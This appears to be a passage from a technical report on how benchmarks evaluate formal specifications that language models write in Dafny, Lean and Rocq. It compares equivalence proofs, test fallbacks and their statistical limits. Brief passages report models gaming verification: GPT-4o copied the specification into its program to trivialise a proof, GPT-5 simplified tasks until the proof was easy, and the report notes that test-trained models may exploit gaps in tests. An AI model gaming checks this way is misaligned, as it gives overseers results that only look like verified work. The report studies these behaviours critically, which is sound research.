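| A and B | 0, 3 and anything below −1 | not proved | not proved |
| A, B and C | 0 and 3 | proved | not proved |
| A, B, C and D | 0 | proved | proved |

Without clause C, the postcondition is too weak, which the ordinary assertion detects. Adding clause D makes it too strong. No ordinary assertion can detect this, because a stronger postcondition implies everything a weaker one does. Checking the code doesn't detect it either, because the code happens to return the first position. Only the statement that should fail does. The same technique works for preconditions, where a call with an invalid input should fail to verify.

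Faria and colleagues gave language models 110 Dafny programs with English comments and tests, and asked for the specifications and everything else Dafny needs for a proof. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together needed at most eight attempts to produce annotations that let Dafny verify 108 of the programs and their tests. The researchers then compared by hand the preconditions and postconditions for all 110 with expert versions, and judged 106 logically equivalent. Of the other four, one had a postcondition that was too strong and three had preconditions that were too weak. None had a postcondition that was too weak, the fault that ordinary assertions are good at catching.

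After the researchers added statements that should fail, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four. But they had already found the faults by reading the specifications, so this doesn't show that a programmer would have thought of the right statements in advance. They also examined 165 of the model's failed attempts. In seven, Dafny had verified the code and only the test assertions failed, because of a weak or missing postcondition, so those specifications would have passed without the tests.

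The solver's limits also affect these checks. Dafny may need a hint that 10 is divisible by 2 before it can prove that a method will report 10 as not prime. A statement that should fail may also fail only because the solver could not find a proof that exists, and an overly strong postcondition then goes unnoticed.

### Clever: a proof against a hidden reference

Thakur and colleagues wanted a score that did not depend on tests at all. Their benchmark, Clever, has 161 of the 164 HumanEval problems, with specifications that people wrote in Lean. Each one took about 25 minutes to write and 15 to review, and some took over an hour. A system under evaluation has to complete four steps:

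1. It reads the English description and writes a specification, without seeing the reference.
2. It proves that its specification is equivalent to the reference.
3. It writes a program.
4. It proves that the program meets the reference specification.

Step 4 uses the reference so that a mistake in the generated specification doesn't also affect the result for the program. Lean checks both proofs, and the problem counts as solved only if both are valid.

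The reference specifications had to be complete. Thakur and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, FVAPPS, in which a language model wrote the specifications. One of its problems is to find the lowest cost of winning an election by paying voters. The specification requires little more than that the result is not negative and not too large, so a program that always returns 0 provably satisfies it.

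The references also had to be non-executable, so that a model could not copy them into its program. In one problem, the program must decide whether a list is a palindrome whose sum is at most w. When the specification defined the result as true exactly when both conditions hold, GPT-4o copied those conditions into its program, which made the proof trivial. Thakur and colleagues then replaced that definition with four implications, such as "if the result is true, the list is a palindrome". This time GPT-4o wrote its own palindrome test, and its proof failed.

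The new version is harder to copy but weaker. None of its implications requires the result to be true when both conditions hold, so a program that always returns false would satisfy it. Preventing copying is still a good reason for the rule in steps 3 and 4, but it matters less for judging a specification by itself. Yang and colleagues, who do only that, call the rule overly restrictive. The rule also means that Clever cannot simply run a reference on test cases.

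The equivalence theorem is that a program satisfies the generated specification on every input if and only if it satisfies the reference on every input. Unusually, it compares the programs that each specification allows rather than the verdicts on individual inputs and outputs, so a specification can link a program's answers on different inputs. For example, one prompt defines the absolute value partly by requiring the same result for x and −x.

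But the theorem is also true whenever no program can satisfy either specification. Suppose both specifications contradict themselves on the empty list, and on all other lists one asks for the largest item and the other for the smallest. No program can satisfy either one, so they count as equivalent. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, found that Claude had proved two such equivalences on Clever. They suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a program that provably satisfies each one. The second suits Clever better, because an input-by-input comparison could reject a correct specification that links different inputs.

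### VeriEquivBench: a proof without a reference

Writing reference specifications by hand limits the size of a benchmark. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) uses none and instead checks whether a model's specification matches its own code. Dafny must prove both that the code does what the specification requires, as in ordinary verification, and that the specification allows nothing else.

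Their example is a method that returns the larger of two integers a and b. The postcondition requires only that the result be at least a. For the second proof, a script takes an arbitrary value, assumes that it satisfies the postcondition, and asserts that it equals the method's result. With a = 1 and b = 5, the arbitrary value could be 3, while the method returns 5, so the assertion is false and the pair gets no credit.

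This in effect requires the strongest postcondition of the code, which the nl2postcond study treated as the ideal but set aside because it is intractable to compute. Here the model has already proposed the postcondition, so Dafny doesn't have to compute it.

As in nl2postcond, the score can be wrong for tasks with several correct outputs. In the array search above, clauses A, B and C permit both 0 and 3, but the code returns only 0. The correct postcondition would therefore fail the second proof, while the overly strong version with clause D would pass. A specification scores only if it describes the code exactly, even where the task description leaves the programmer a choice.

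Code can also match its specification and still solve the wrong problem. Zeng and colleagues therefore have a language model translate the specification back into English so that the user can compare it with the original request. In their experiments, Claude 4 stood in for the user. This comparison is not a proof, so the formal guarantee covers the match between specification and code but not the match between specification and intent.

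The benchmark contains 2,389 problems, most of them from the programming site LeetCode. Zeng and colleagues tested three commercial models on a newly written subset and gave each four attempts per problem. GPT-5 did best on the two-way proof, with 2.65%, but it produced many of its matched pairs by simplifying the task until the proof was easy. Claude 4 Sonnet produced valid Dafny code for 73.79% of the problems but solved none of them. Claude 4 Sonnet had solved 75.81% of the problems in CloverBench, an older and simple set.

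The two-way proof can also check existing benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues applied it to 50 expert-written programs from the collection of Misu and colleagues. An earlier review had found that 10% of these specifications did not capture the intended behaviour, and the proof revealed nine more programs with ambiguous specifications or faulty code. One specification omitted the requirement that the array's length must not change. On three complete older benchmarks, between 43% and 76% of the entries passed. Zeng and colleagues see this as a serious quality problem, but some of the failures may come from Dafny's solver or from specifications that rightly allow several outputs, so the pass rates are better read as a lower bound on quality.

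### The case for proofs, and what low scores measure

An equivalence proof doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test cases. The sum-based postcondition for removeElement can pass any number of badly chosen tests, but it can't be proved equivalent because the result [5,4,2,1] is a counterexample. Thakur and colleagues left tests out of their final score because tests cover only part of a program's behaviour. A model trained against a fixed test suite may also learn to exploit its gaps. An equivalence proof leaves no such gaps between the two specifications, and anyone can recheck it in Lean without trusting the evaluators. Thakur and colleagues hope to reuse the certified pairs of English descriptions and specifications as training data.

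Almost no generated specifications passed when full equivalence proofs were required in 2025. Thakur and colleagues tried six combinations of model and proof method on Clever, with 600 seconds per problem. Between 71% and 87% of the generated specifications compiled, but each combination proved only one to three of the 161 equivalent to the reference. The best combination proved 14 programs correct. The only problem on which any combination completed all four steps asks for the sum of two integers. Even this problem's reference specification is slightly indirect, since it requires that subtracting both inputs from the result leave zero.

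Such scores cannot distinguish a wrong specification from a correct one that lacks a proof. In Clever, GPT-4o certified one specification when it wrote both the specifications and the proofs. Three were certified when COPRA, a proof-search agent built on the same model, wrote the proofs instead. The method for writing specifications was the same, so better proof search probably explains the increase, though the numbers are too small to exclude chance. Yang and colleagues object to Clever mainly because it measures the ability to write specifications and the ability to prove things about them together, and they prove only single test cases. Ye and colleagues use tests when a proof fails.

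By 2026 the provers had improved enough that this objection was much weaker on Clever. Sosso and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 as agents that could use Lean's tools and revise their work. The best result was 59 of 161 problems solved from start to finish. The agents had different tools and time limits from the 2025 systems, so the improvement doesn't come from the models alone.

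The reasons for the remaining failures had changed too. In its first run, Claude proved 59 specifications equivalent to the reference. Of the other 102 attempts, only four ran out of time. Claude blamed 66 on a faulty reference, 22 on a different but defensible reading of the description, nine on its own specification, and one on both specifications. A model's account of its own failures needs checking, and Sosso and colleagues sent their full audit to the Clever team, who accepted all of its findings about the benchmark, including errors in 80 of the 161 references.

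Even for the 80 problems whose references the audit found sound, Claude's first two runs produced a specification that it considered a fair reading of the description in 77 cases, but an equivalence proof in only 61. The readings most often differed at the edge of the valid inputs, for instance over what should happen when an input is outside them. An equivalence proof covers every input, but it shows only that the specification agrees with one person's reading of the English description.

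Ye and colleagues make the more practical objection that a developer who already has a correct reference doesn't need to generate another specification. That limits the use of Clever's method outside benchmarks, but it's a weak argument against using references to measure models, which Ye and colleagues also do. Lahiri's 2024 objection, that an equivalence check gives no partial credit, applies however strong the prover is. A specification that omits one clause fails just as the trivial specification "true" does, so a developer comparing two imperfect models can't tell which is closer.

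## Verina in 2025: try a proof first, then fall back on tests

Clever credits a specification only if a prover shows it equivalent to the reference. At about the same time, Ye and colleagues built Verina, the collection of 189 Lean tasks that includes removeElement. Verina tries a proof first and uses tests if the proof attempt fails. A specification can therefore pass by proof or by tests alone, and the evaluator records which.

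### The tasks and their tests

Of the 189 tasks, 108 come from two collections of human-written Dafny programs. Ye and colleagues translated 49 of these by hand and had OpenAI's o3-mini translate the other 59, then inspected and corrected the results. The remaining 81 tasks are harder and were written by students in a course on theorem proving, who drew on sites such as LeetCode. Ye and colleagues selected and edited the best submissions. At least two people reviewed every task. For 46 tasks there is also a proof that the reference program meets the reference specification. For the others, the evidence for this comes from tests and manual review.

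The median task has 5 positive tests and 12 negative ones, and no task has more than 13 positive or 27 negative tests. Each task's positive tests together run every line of a Python version of its reference code. Ye and colleagues measured coverage in Python because Lean has no robust tool for it. For some tasks, o4-mini wrote the Python version and people checked it. Full coverage in Python doesn't guarantee full coverage in Lean, because the Lean program may treat two cases separately where the Python version handles both in one line.

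Verina has at least three negative tests derived from each positive test, except on tasks with a true-or-false output. Those tasks need only one negative test per input, because the only wrong output is the opposite one. For removeElement, by contrast, the array [1,2,3,4,5] with k = 2 has infinitely many wrong outputs.

### Four relations and the tests that replace them

The evaluator checks the precondition and the postcondition separately, each in both directions. As before, P and Q are the reference precondition and postcondition, and P′ and Q′ are the generated ones. Each relation must hold for every input x and, if the relation involves y, for every output y.

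| Relation | Formula | Fault if it fails | What the tests check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition is sound | P(x) implies P′(x) | P′ is too strong | P′ accepts the input of every positive test |
| Precondition is complete | P′(x) implies P(x) | P′ is too weak | P′ rejects every invalid input |
| Postcondition is sound | P(x) and Q′(x, y) imply Q(x, y) | Q′ is too weak | Q′ rejects every wrong output |
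| Postcondition is complete | P(x) and Q(x, y) imply Q′(x, y) | Q′ is too strong | Q′ accepts every correct output |

A precondition that is too strong counts as unsound because it excludes some valid inputs, so a program that fails only on those inputs would still pass.

The last column follows from the formulas once a test supplies values for x and y, because we already know whether the reference accepts those values. For example, in the formula for a complete postcondition, P and Q are both true on the positive test with output [1,2,4,5], so the implication holds exactly when Q′ is true. On the negative test with output [1,2,4], Q is false, which makes the implication true regardless of Q′. The evaluator skips this test because it provides no information about completeness.

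For a sound postcondition, Q′ must imply Q instead. Q is true for the output [1,2,4,5], so the implication holds. Q is false for [1,2,4], so the implication holds only if Q′ rejects that output. The same reasoning gives the two checks on preconditions.

After this simplification, the evaluator no longer needs to run the reference specification. The reference affects the result only through the test labels, which Ye and colleagues checked against it beforehand. A mistake in the reference therefore affects the fallback's score only if a test depends on it, whereas in Clever a single mistake can make the equivalence proof impossible. But a correct clause in the reference adds nothing to the check if no negative test violates it.

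On the five-item array, k = 4 exposes the faulty precondition k < size − 1 from earlier, and k = 5 exposes k < size + 1. Only a position equal to the array's length can reveal the second fault. Another negative test that Ye and colleagues print for removeElement, with the one-item array [1] and k = 2, misses it. The faulty condition requires k < 2 for that array, so it rejects the input as the reference does.

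Language models make similar mistakes at the boundary. In a task about the k most frequent items in a list, o4-mini required k to be smaller than the number of distinct items, although the two may be equal. A positive test with the list [5] and k = 1 catches this. In another task, neither of two lists may contain repeated items, and every item of the first must occur in the second. For the precondition, o4-mini wrote only "true", which a negative test with [1,1] as the first list catches. Preconditions that were too weak were much more common than ones that were too strong (10.7% against 0.6% for o4-mini). The prompt may have contributed to this, since it included an instruction to make preconditions as permissive as possible.

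Testing only the postcondition would miss such errors. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives several specifications for a function that may return any integer larger than its input x. One has the correct postcondition, y > x, but its precondition, x > 0, is too strict. It gets perfect scores on correct and incorrect outputs but accepts only one of the three required inputs −1, 0 and 1. With the precondition "false", the postcondition scores remain perfect although the specification accepts no input. Verina's first relation would catch both errors.

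The same specifications also point to a weakness in positive tests. The postcondition y = x + 1 is too strong, because x + 2 is also correct. Nair and colleagues list both outputs for every input, so the postcondition accepts only half of them. If they had listed only x + 1, the postcondition would have passed. Verina's tests seem to list one correct output per input, because they are also used to grade generated programs, whose output must equal the expected one. On any task that allows several answers, the tests would miss a postcondition that accepts only the listed answer.

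### From a proof attempt to a random search

For each of the four relations, the evaluator works through these steps:

1. A language model tries to prove the relation in Lean for all inputs and outputs. If Lean accepts the proof, the relation holds and no tests are necessary.
2. If the attempt is inconclusive, the evaluator inserts the values of one test after another. Lean then tries to decide each resulting statement, which means computing whether it is true or false.
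3. If Lean has no procedure for computing the answer, a tactic called "plausible" tries random values in search of a counterexample. (A tactic is a command that Lean runs on a statement to be proved.)
4. The evaluator also tests the negation of the relation and keeps the more conclusive of the two results.

There are four possible verdicts. The relation "holds" if there is a proof. It "does not hold" if a test provides a counterexample, which is as conclusive as a proof if the test is labeled correctly. It "might hold" if every test passes. If no step gives an answer, the verdict is "unknown". For example, the precondition k < size − 1 gets "does not hold" for soundness. For completeness it can get no worse than "might hold", because every input it accepts is valid.

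The reference postcondition for removeElement never needs the random search. Its clauses refer only to positions in a finite array, so Lean can check them all once a test has fixed the array. The search is for candidates like this one, invented for this report, which requires that, for every integer v, the result contains v as many times as the original array does, or one time fewer if v is the removed item.

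Lean can't check every integer, so it can't decide this statement even with the test values filled in. For the wrong output [1,2,4], the statement is false only at v = 5, because the output should contain 5 and doesn't. The plausible tactic draws an integer, substitutes it for v and evaluates the result. It repeats this until it finds a failure or reaches its limit, which Ye and colleagues set at 1,000 draws. When it draws 5, it shows that the candidate correctly rejects [1,2,4].

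Testing the negation helps here too. To show that the candidate rejects [1,2,4], the evaluator must show that some integer occurs the wrong number of times. A search for counterexamples can't confirm this directly, but it can refute the opposite claim, that every integer occurs the right number of times. For the correct output [1,2,4,5], no counterexample exists. After 1,000 unsuccessful draws, the evaluator has good reason to think the candidate accepts this output, but no proof.

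Like the earlier candidate based on sums, this one passes all the published tests for this input but ignores order and accepts [5,4,2,1]. More random draws can't reveal this, because the test fixes the array, the position and the output, leaving only v to vary. "Property-based testing" usually means generating new inputs, but Verina's random values fill only the quantified variables inside the specification. The median task has five positive and twelve negative tests, however many values are drawn.

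Sometimes the random search can't help. In a task about the longest increasing subsequence of a list, o4-mini wrote a postcondition with a condition on every possible list of integers, and the evaluator returned "unknown". Such a condition might say that no increasing subsequence of the input is longer than the result. A random list is hardly ever a subsequence of the input, so almost none of the draws would test the claim about length.

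### What a larger budget changes

Ye and colleagues varied the number of random draws from 10 to 2,000 for o4-mini's specifications and repeated each setting with five random seeds. In every setting, 24.1% of the specifications did not compile.

| Random draws | Proved | Passed, all tests decided by Lean | Passed with the random search | Shown wrong | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 38.7% | 2.1% | 21.0% | 10.5% |
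| 100 | 3.7% | 38.7% | 5.6% | 21.3% | 7.3% |
| 1,000 | 3.7% | 38.7% | 5.7% | 21.3% | 7.2% |
| 2,000 | 3.7% | 38.7% | 5.7% | 21.3% | 7.2% |

Ten draws are too few, but the results hardly change beyond 100, and the seeds make little difference. This supports the choice of 1,000 draws. It doesn't show that the test suite is large enough, since every row uses the same tests. Checking that would require varying the number of tests, as Zhang and Zhai did with their mutants.

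The candidate based on counts may show why more searching for counterexamples lets more specifications pass. If the tactic drew v uniformly from −100 to 100, ten draws would include 5 only about 5% of the time, and 1,000 draws about 99% of the time. Until a draw hits 5, the evaluator can't establish that the candidate rejects [1,2,4], and the result probably stays "unknown". Extra draws therefore mostly turn "unknown" results into passes, and the share of specifications shown wrong rose by only 0.3 percentage points.

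The verdict "might hold" covers two degrees of certainty. For the 38.7%, Lean computed the answer to every test, so the only doubt is about cases outside the suite. For the 5.7%, some test results may also be in doubt, because failing to find a counterexample is weaker evidence than computing the answer.

These percentages don't fully match other results in the same paper. The specifications that were proved or passed add up to 48.1% here, but the comparison with proofs gives 51.0% for the same model. In a breakdown by relation, o4-mini's four failure rates add up to 17.1%, so at most 17.1% of its specifications could have failed, compared with 21.3% here. The tables apparently use different runs or counting rules, so differences of a few points between them mean little.

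### How often proofs succeeded, and what 20 inspections support

Ye and colleagues tested what the proof step contributed by having o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 try to prove specifications that the two models had written.

| Specifications written by | Passed the tests | Proved by o4-mini | Proved by Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 51.0% | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 41.6% | 3.7% | 2.6% |

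Proofs succeeded for less than 4% of the specifications in every combination. Without the tests, o4-mini's score would have been based on the equivalent of seven tasks out of 189.

Every specification proved equivalent to the reference also passed the tests. Such a specification must pass any correctly labelled test, so a failure would have meant a mislabelled test or a software fault. The result is reassuring about the evaluator, but it is little evidence that the tests are thorough.

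Ye and colleagues randomly selected 20 specifications that had passed the tests but had no proof, and inspected them by hand. The tests had given the right answer in all 20 cases. The researchers conclude that testing is highly accurate in practice and that provers were not yet reliable enough to replace it.

Twenty successes in a row don't show that such passes are always correct. The 95% upper bound from earlier, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is 13.9% for n = 20, so nearly 14% of all such passes could still be wrong. The calculation fits here better than it does for the tests themselves, because this was a random sample from a definite population.

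For o4-mini, 47.3% of the specifications passed without a proof. If 14% of those were wrong, the share of correct specifications would be about 44% instead of 51%, a drop of 6.6 percentage points. Lowering the bound on the error rate to 1% would require inspecting about 300 passes without finding a mistake.

The bound also holds only if the inspectors judged correctly. In Lahiri's study of Dafny specifications, people had labelled some weak postconditions as strong, and a similar mistake among the 20 would make the tests look more reliable than they are. The sample is still good evidence that most passes are correct, but it is too small to show how rare the incorrect ones are.

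The low proof rates come from early 2025 models. Sosso and colleagues noted in May 2026 that Verina's prover rarely settles a check, but in their own experiments Claude Opus 4.6 proved 59 specifications equivalent on Clever. Proofs about programs have also become more common on Verina. In the 2025 study, the best model proved a given program correct on 4.9% of tasks in one attempt. *P³* (2026), which describes a method for planning a program and its proof together, reports solving 74.6% of tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and 72.0% with Gemini 3 Pro. Those systems could choose their own program and repair their work. They were also given the specification, so the percentages measure how well models write code and proofs, not specifications.

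A stronger prover could turn many verdicts of "might hold" into "holds". It could also correct some of them by proving that the two specifications differ, for instance by finding the counterexample [5,4,2,1] for the candidate based on counts. Ye and colleagues expect their evaluator to improve in this way. Their code repository already has an option to evaluate specifications with grind, a newer automatic tactic. The option is off in the example configuration and requires a newer version of Lean.

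Better specifications don't help if the prover is too weak to show that they match the reference. Nair and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write specifications for all 189 tasks in four different setups, then ran BEq+, an automatic search for equivalence proofs. In the best setup, it found proofs for four tasks (2.1%). One was integer square root, where the generated postcondition and the reference impose the same two inequalities. For a task that sorts a list and removes duplicates, the generated and reference specifications seem to describe the same result in different terms, but the search found no proof.

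### Where the evaluator has no answer

Ye and colleagues call the rate of unknown results relatively low and take it as a sign that their evaluator is reliable. That is fair for preconditions, where no model's rate exceeds 8.5% across the whole benchmark. Postconditions are harder to evaluate, especially on the 81 tasks written by students. The table shows the completeness results for postconditions on those tasks. A postcondition is complete if it accepts every correct output. The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out postconditions that did not compile.

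| Model | Did not compile | Passed | Failed | Unknown | Unknown among those that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.4% | 6.4% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 3% |
| o4-mini | 30.4% | 36.8% | 5.2% | 27.7% | 40% |
| o3 | 34.6% | 39.5% | 3.5% | 22.5% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 41.0% | 27.7% | 2.2% | 29.1% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.0 | 37.5% | 29.6% | 3.0% | 29.9% | 48% |

The evaluator reached no verdict on this relation for almost 30% of Claude Opus 4.0's postconditions. That is nearly half of those it could work with, since many others did not compile. GPT-4o mini has almost no unknown results, mainly because nine in ten of its postconditions failed earlier. Ye and colleagues observe that more capable models tend to write specifications with a more complicated logical structure, so the evaluator has the most trouble with the models people most want to measure.

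Unknown results are less frequent for soundness, at 23.5% for Claude Opus 4.0 on the same tasks. One likely reason is that many postconditions have several clauses. Rejecting a wrong output requires showing only that one clause is false, whereas accepting a correct output requires showing that every clause is true, including the hardest to decide.

To show this uncertainty, the paper gives each score a range. The lower end counts every unknown result as a failure, and the upper end counts every one as a success. The completeness score in the table could be from 29.6% to 59.5% for Claude Opus 4.0 and from 39.5% to 62.0% for o3. These ranges overlap too much to show which model writes better postconditions on these tasks.

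Unknown results also limit what the 20 inspections can show. The inspected specifications had all passed, so the evaluator could handle them. Nobody sampled the ones that were too complicated for it, and those could contain more errors.

### The published scores and their dates

In the first version of the paper, from May 2025, o4-mini scored highest, with 51.0% of its specifications passing all four checks. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 45.0%, GPT-4.1 42.6% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 41.6%. The version Ye and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026 added o3, which scored 52.3%. These are pass@1 scores, estimated from five answers per task, with unknown results counted as failures.

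Tests showed that only 3.1% of o4-mini's postconditions were too weak and 2.7% too strong, but 22.7% did not compile, often because they used incorrect syntax or library functions that don't exist in Lean. The score therefore depends in large part on how well a model can write Lean. Adding the reference program to the prompt made little difference: o4-mini went from 51.0% to 50.6%, GPT-4.1 from 42.6% to 43.9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 45.0% to 43.3%.

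More recent models have worked on the same tasks, but their scores are not directly comparable. The 2026 paper on AuXSpec, a training method, reports Verina scores for models its own team trained. In an October 2026 paper, Nair and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol once on each task in each of four setups, for a total of 756 attempts. Of these, 185 passed the tests, 469 failed and 102 had no result. Inspection showed that 357 of the 469 failures involved errors in the evaluation software. For the other 112, there was too little evidence to say whether the specification was wrong.

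With Verina's own prompts, 173 of the 189 specifications compiled but none passed, because the software had lost parts of them before running the tests. The best setup passed on 95 of the 165 tasks with a result, or 57.6%. This score is slightly higher than o3's, but it is very weak evidence of how much better the newer model is, because it covers only postconditions, omits 24 tasks and counts software errors as failures.

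A specification can get a wrong score when Lean cannot decide a test, as happened in the task about sorting and removing duplicates. GPT-5.6 Sol's postcondition says that the result has no repeated items, is in strictly increasing order and contains the same values as the input. One negative test pairs the input [5,2,2,5] with the output [2,2,5], which the postcondition excludes because 2 is repeated. Lean had no procedure for deciding the whole statement, so the software recorded a failure on this test and on the other 19 for the task. The specification scored zero on both correct and incorrect outputs, although no test had produced a counterexample.

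## Coins and Verus-SpecGym in 2026: checking one case at a time

Coins, the evaluation framework of Yang and colleagues, turns each test case into a small statement to prove, as Lahiri's symbolic tests did in Dafny. This approach falls between running a specification on test cases and proving it equivalent to a reference. In Coins, a language model writes the proofs and Rocq checks them, so the specification may use anything that Rocq can express.

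### From a test case to a Rocq proof

One of the 164 HumanEval problems asks for a function that sorts the items at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, and leaves the other items where they are. The hand-written reference specification has three clauses: the output is a rearrangement of the input, the items at the other positions stay the same, and the items at positions divisible by three are in order.

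In an example made up for this report, the input is [9,1,3,7,8,6,2] and the correct output is [2,1,3,7,8,6,9]. To confirm that a specification accepts this pair, the language model must write a proof that every clause holds for these two lists, and Rocq must accept the proof. Two clauses of the reference specification only require comparing numbers. The rearrangement clause is harder, because the model must either find the right lemma in Rocq's library or build the rearrangement out of small steps.

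Six models each wrote one specification per problem, given the English description and the reference program in Python. Every specification then went through four stages:

1. **Syntax.** Rocq must be able to compile the specification.
2. **First positive case.** The prover must show that the specification accepts the correct output of the first test. It has three attempts and sees Rocq's error message after each failure.
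3. **All positive cases.** The prover does the same for every positive test, about 756 per problem, with the first proof as a model for the others.
4. **Negative cases.** Each problem has ten wrong outputs. The specification fails if the prover can show that it accepts any of them.

Yang and colleagues used the hand-written references to choose the prover, not to compute these scores. They tested which model could confirm the most references on all positive cases. Gemini 3 Pro Preview confirmed 50, Claude 4.5 Opus 32, GPT-5 27 and DeepSeek-V3.1 none, so Gemini was the prover for every model's specifications, including its own.

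| Specifications written by | Compiled | First case proved | All positive cases proved | Also passed negative cases | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 128 | 100 | 46 | 46 | 28.05% |
| GPT-5 | 110 | 76 | 25 | 25 | 15.24% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98 | 74 | 24 | 24 | 14.63% |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 20 | 7 | 7 | 4.27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32 | 25 | 3 | 3 | 1.83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1.22% |

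The three older or weaker models lost most of their specifications at the first stage. Of the top three models' 156 specifications that did not compile, 45% mixed up types, such as natural numbers and integers, which Rocq keeps separate. Another 22% used library functions without importing them. As on Verina, a good part of the score depends on whether a model can write the language at all.

### What a failed proof costs

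Gemini confirmed only 30.49% of the 164 hand-written references on all positive cases. Most of the other 114 probably failed because Gemini couldn't find a proof, since researchers with years of experience in theorem proving wrote the references and cross-checked them. Some references may still reject a correct output. Yang and colleagues don't claim that they are beyond doubt, and the audit of Clever shows that a reviewed set can contain many errors.

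The paper describes several ways in which this happens. Rocq represents its basic natural numbers as chains of "one more than", so evaluating a large number in a test can overflow the memory stack. Proofs about rearranged lists go wrong when the model works from the definition and doesn't use the library's lemmas. Sometimes the model writes an argument for each clause, but Rocq proves the easy clauses automatically, so the argument for the first clause gets applied to the third.

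Because all 756 proofs must succeed, even a small chance of failure on each case matters. Suppose a specification is correct and the prover succeeds in 90% of its attempts. With three attempts per case, it fails on a case with probability 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If the cases were independent, the chance of proving all 756 would be 0.999^756, or about 47%. They are not independent, since the prover reuses its first proof, but the calculation shows why a competent prover can still reject about half of the correct specifications.

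A single test generally isn't enough to establish that a specification is right. Yang and colleagues read the sharp fall between the second and third stages as evidence of this, but it is weak evidence. The number of references falls by 60% between the two stages, from 124 to 50. The number of generated specifications falls by 54% for Gemini and by about two thirds for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus. If specifications that are presumably right drop out at much the same rate as generated ones, the fall reflects the difficulty of proving hundreds of cases at least as much as it reflects errors.

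More direct evidence shows that changing the prover changes the score. GPT-5, acting as its own prover, confirmed 12 of its specifications on all positive cases, while Gemini confirmed 25 of the same set. Averaged over the six models, replacing self-checking with Gemini raised the share confirmed by 3.05 percentage points. Replacing the model's own specifications with the human references raised it by 5.08 points.

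Even Gemini, the best prover, wrongly failed some specifications. It proved the first case for only 74 of the specifications that Claude 4.5 Opus wrote, while Claude itself proved it for 83. Rocq accepted all 83 proofs, so at least nine specifications that Coins dropped at the second stage do accept the first correct output.

Gemini's lead may come partly from checking its own specifications. Yang and colleagues argue that this helped Gemini little, because the other strong models did no better on all positive cases when they checked theirs. But GPT-5 and Claude are weaker provers on the references too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect. On the first case, Claude did better than Gemini on Claude's specifications but worse on the human ones (119 against 124), which suggests that a model finds proofs more easily about specifications in its own style. If so, this advantage explains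 some of the gap between 28% and 15%.

Style also affects how many proofs are found. Yang and colleagues wrote a second version of their references that replaced custom recursive functions, which Rocq can evaluate, with relations defined by rules. The two versions were supposed to mean the same thing, but Gemini found clearly fewer proofs with the second. A model that tends to write such relations instead of functions will therefore score lower on Coins, even if its specifications are just as accurate.

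For these reasons, Gemini's 28.05% is hard to interpret as the share of its specifications that are correct. It is more meaningful when compared with the 30.49% for the human-written references, and by that comparison Gemini comes close to the human experts. A model could still score higher than the references, because some generated specifications are easier to prove things about than the reference for the same problem.

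Some failures occur because the specification is wrong. One problem asks for the first of the longest strings in a list. Claude 4.5 Opus tried to express "first" by requiring every position of the chosen string to come no later than any position of a longest string. For the list ["a","a"], the string "a" is at positions 0 and 1, so the specification requires 1 to be at most 0. It therefore rejects every answer, and no prover could have confirmed it. But Coins never tries to prove that a specification rejects a correct output, so this case gets the same result as a correct specification with a difficult proof.

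### Why nothing failed on the negative cases

The fourth stage eliminated none of the 107 generated specifications that reached it, and all 50 confirmed references passed too. Yang and colleagues conclude that a specification that passes all the positive tests is usually precise enough to reject wrong outputs as well. They say this is because the varied tests leave little freedom and there are few ways to be vague about such simple programs.

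The first reason isn't very convincing, since positive tests never expose a postcondition that is too weak. If anything, the third stage favours weak specifications, because each clause a model leaves out is one fewer to prove.

The fourth stage's procedure suggests another explanation. For each wrong output, the model must first answer whether it can produce a valid proof that the specification accepts that output. The stage records a rejection if the model answers no, without any proof being attempted, or if it answers yes and its proof fails. A weak specification is therefore caught only if the model both recognizes that it accepts a wrong output and proves it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that passing the stage doesn't guarantee that a specification rejects all ten cases, and they skip the proof of rejection because it can be harder.

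The ten cases may also be less varied than they look. A script altered the reference program by swapping operators or changing constants, and a language model added subtler faults where needed. The script then ran the altered programs on test inputs and sampled ten outputs that differed from the correct ones. The 164 problems had 620 altered programs in total, fewer than four each on average, so several of the ten outputs often come from the same fault.

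In Coins, the check found no case where any of GPT-5's 25 surviving specifications accepted a wrong output. This perfect record is surprising given the results of other studies. In Zhang and Zhai's study, little more than half of GPT-5's sets of postconditions that passed the tests also caught every mutant. The tasks and mutants differ, so this comparison can't show that Coins missed anything.

Yang and colleagues may also be right for a reason they don't give. The models saw the reference program, so they could write a specification that restates it as a recursive function and requires the result to equal that function's value. Such a specification can't be too weak, and it is among the easiest to confirm because Rocq only has to compute. The third stage may therefore let through mostly specifications of this kind. One could test how much the fourth stage can detect by deleting a clause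 from each confirmed reference and counting how many of the damaged versions it catches.

### Nine equivalence proofs on 29 problems

Yang and colleagues also tested how many of the surviving specifications they could prove equivalent to the references. For each problem they kept the surviving specification from the highest-ranked model, which gave them 59 specifications. They compared these with the 50 references that had passed the same stages. The two groups had 29 problems in common.

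The prover established both implications for nine of the 29 problems (31.0%), only one for three, and neither for 17. The 31.0% is a share of the problems where both the human and the generated specification had passed, not of all 59 generated specifications that passed.

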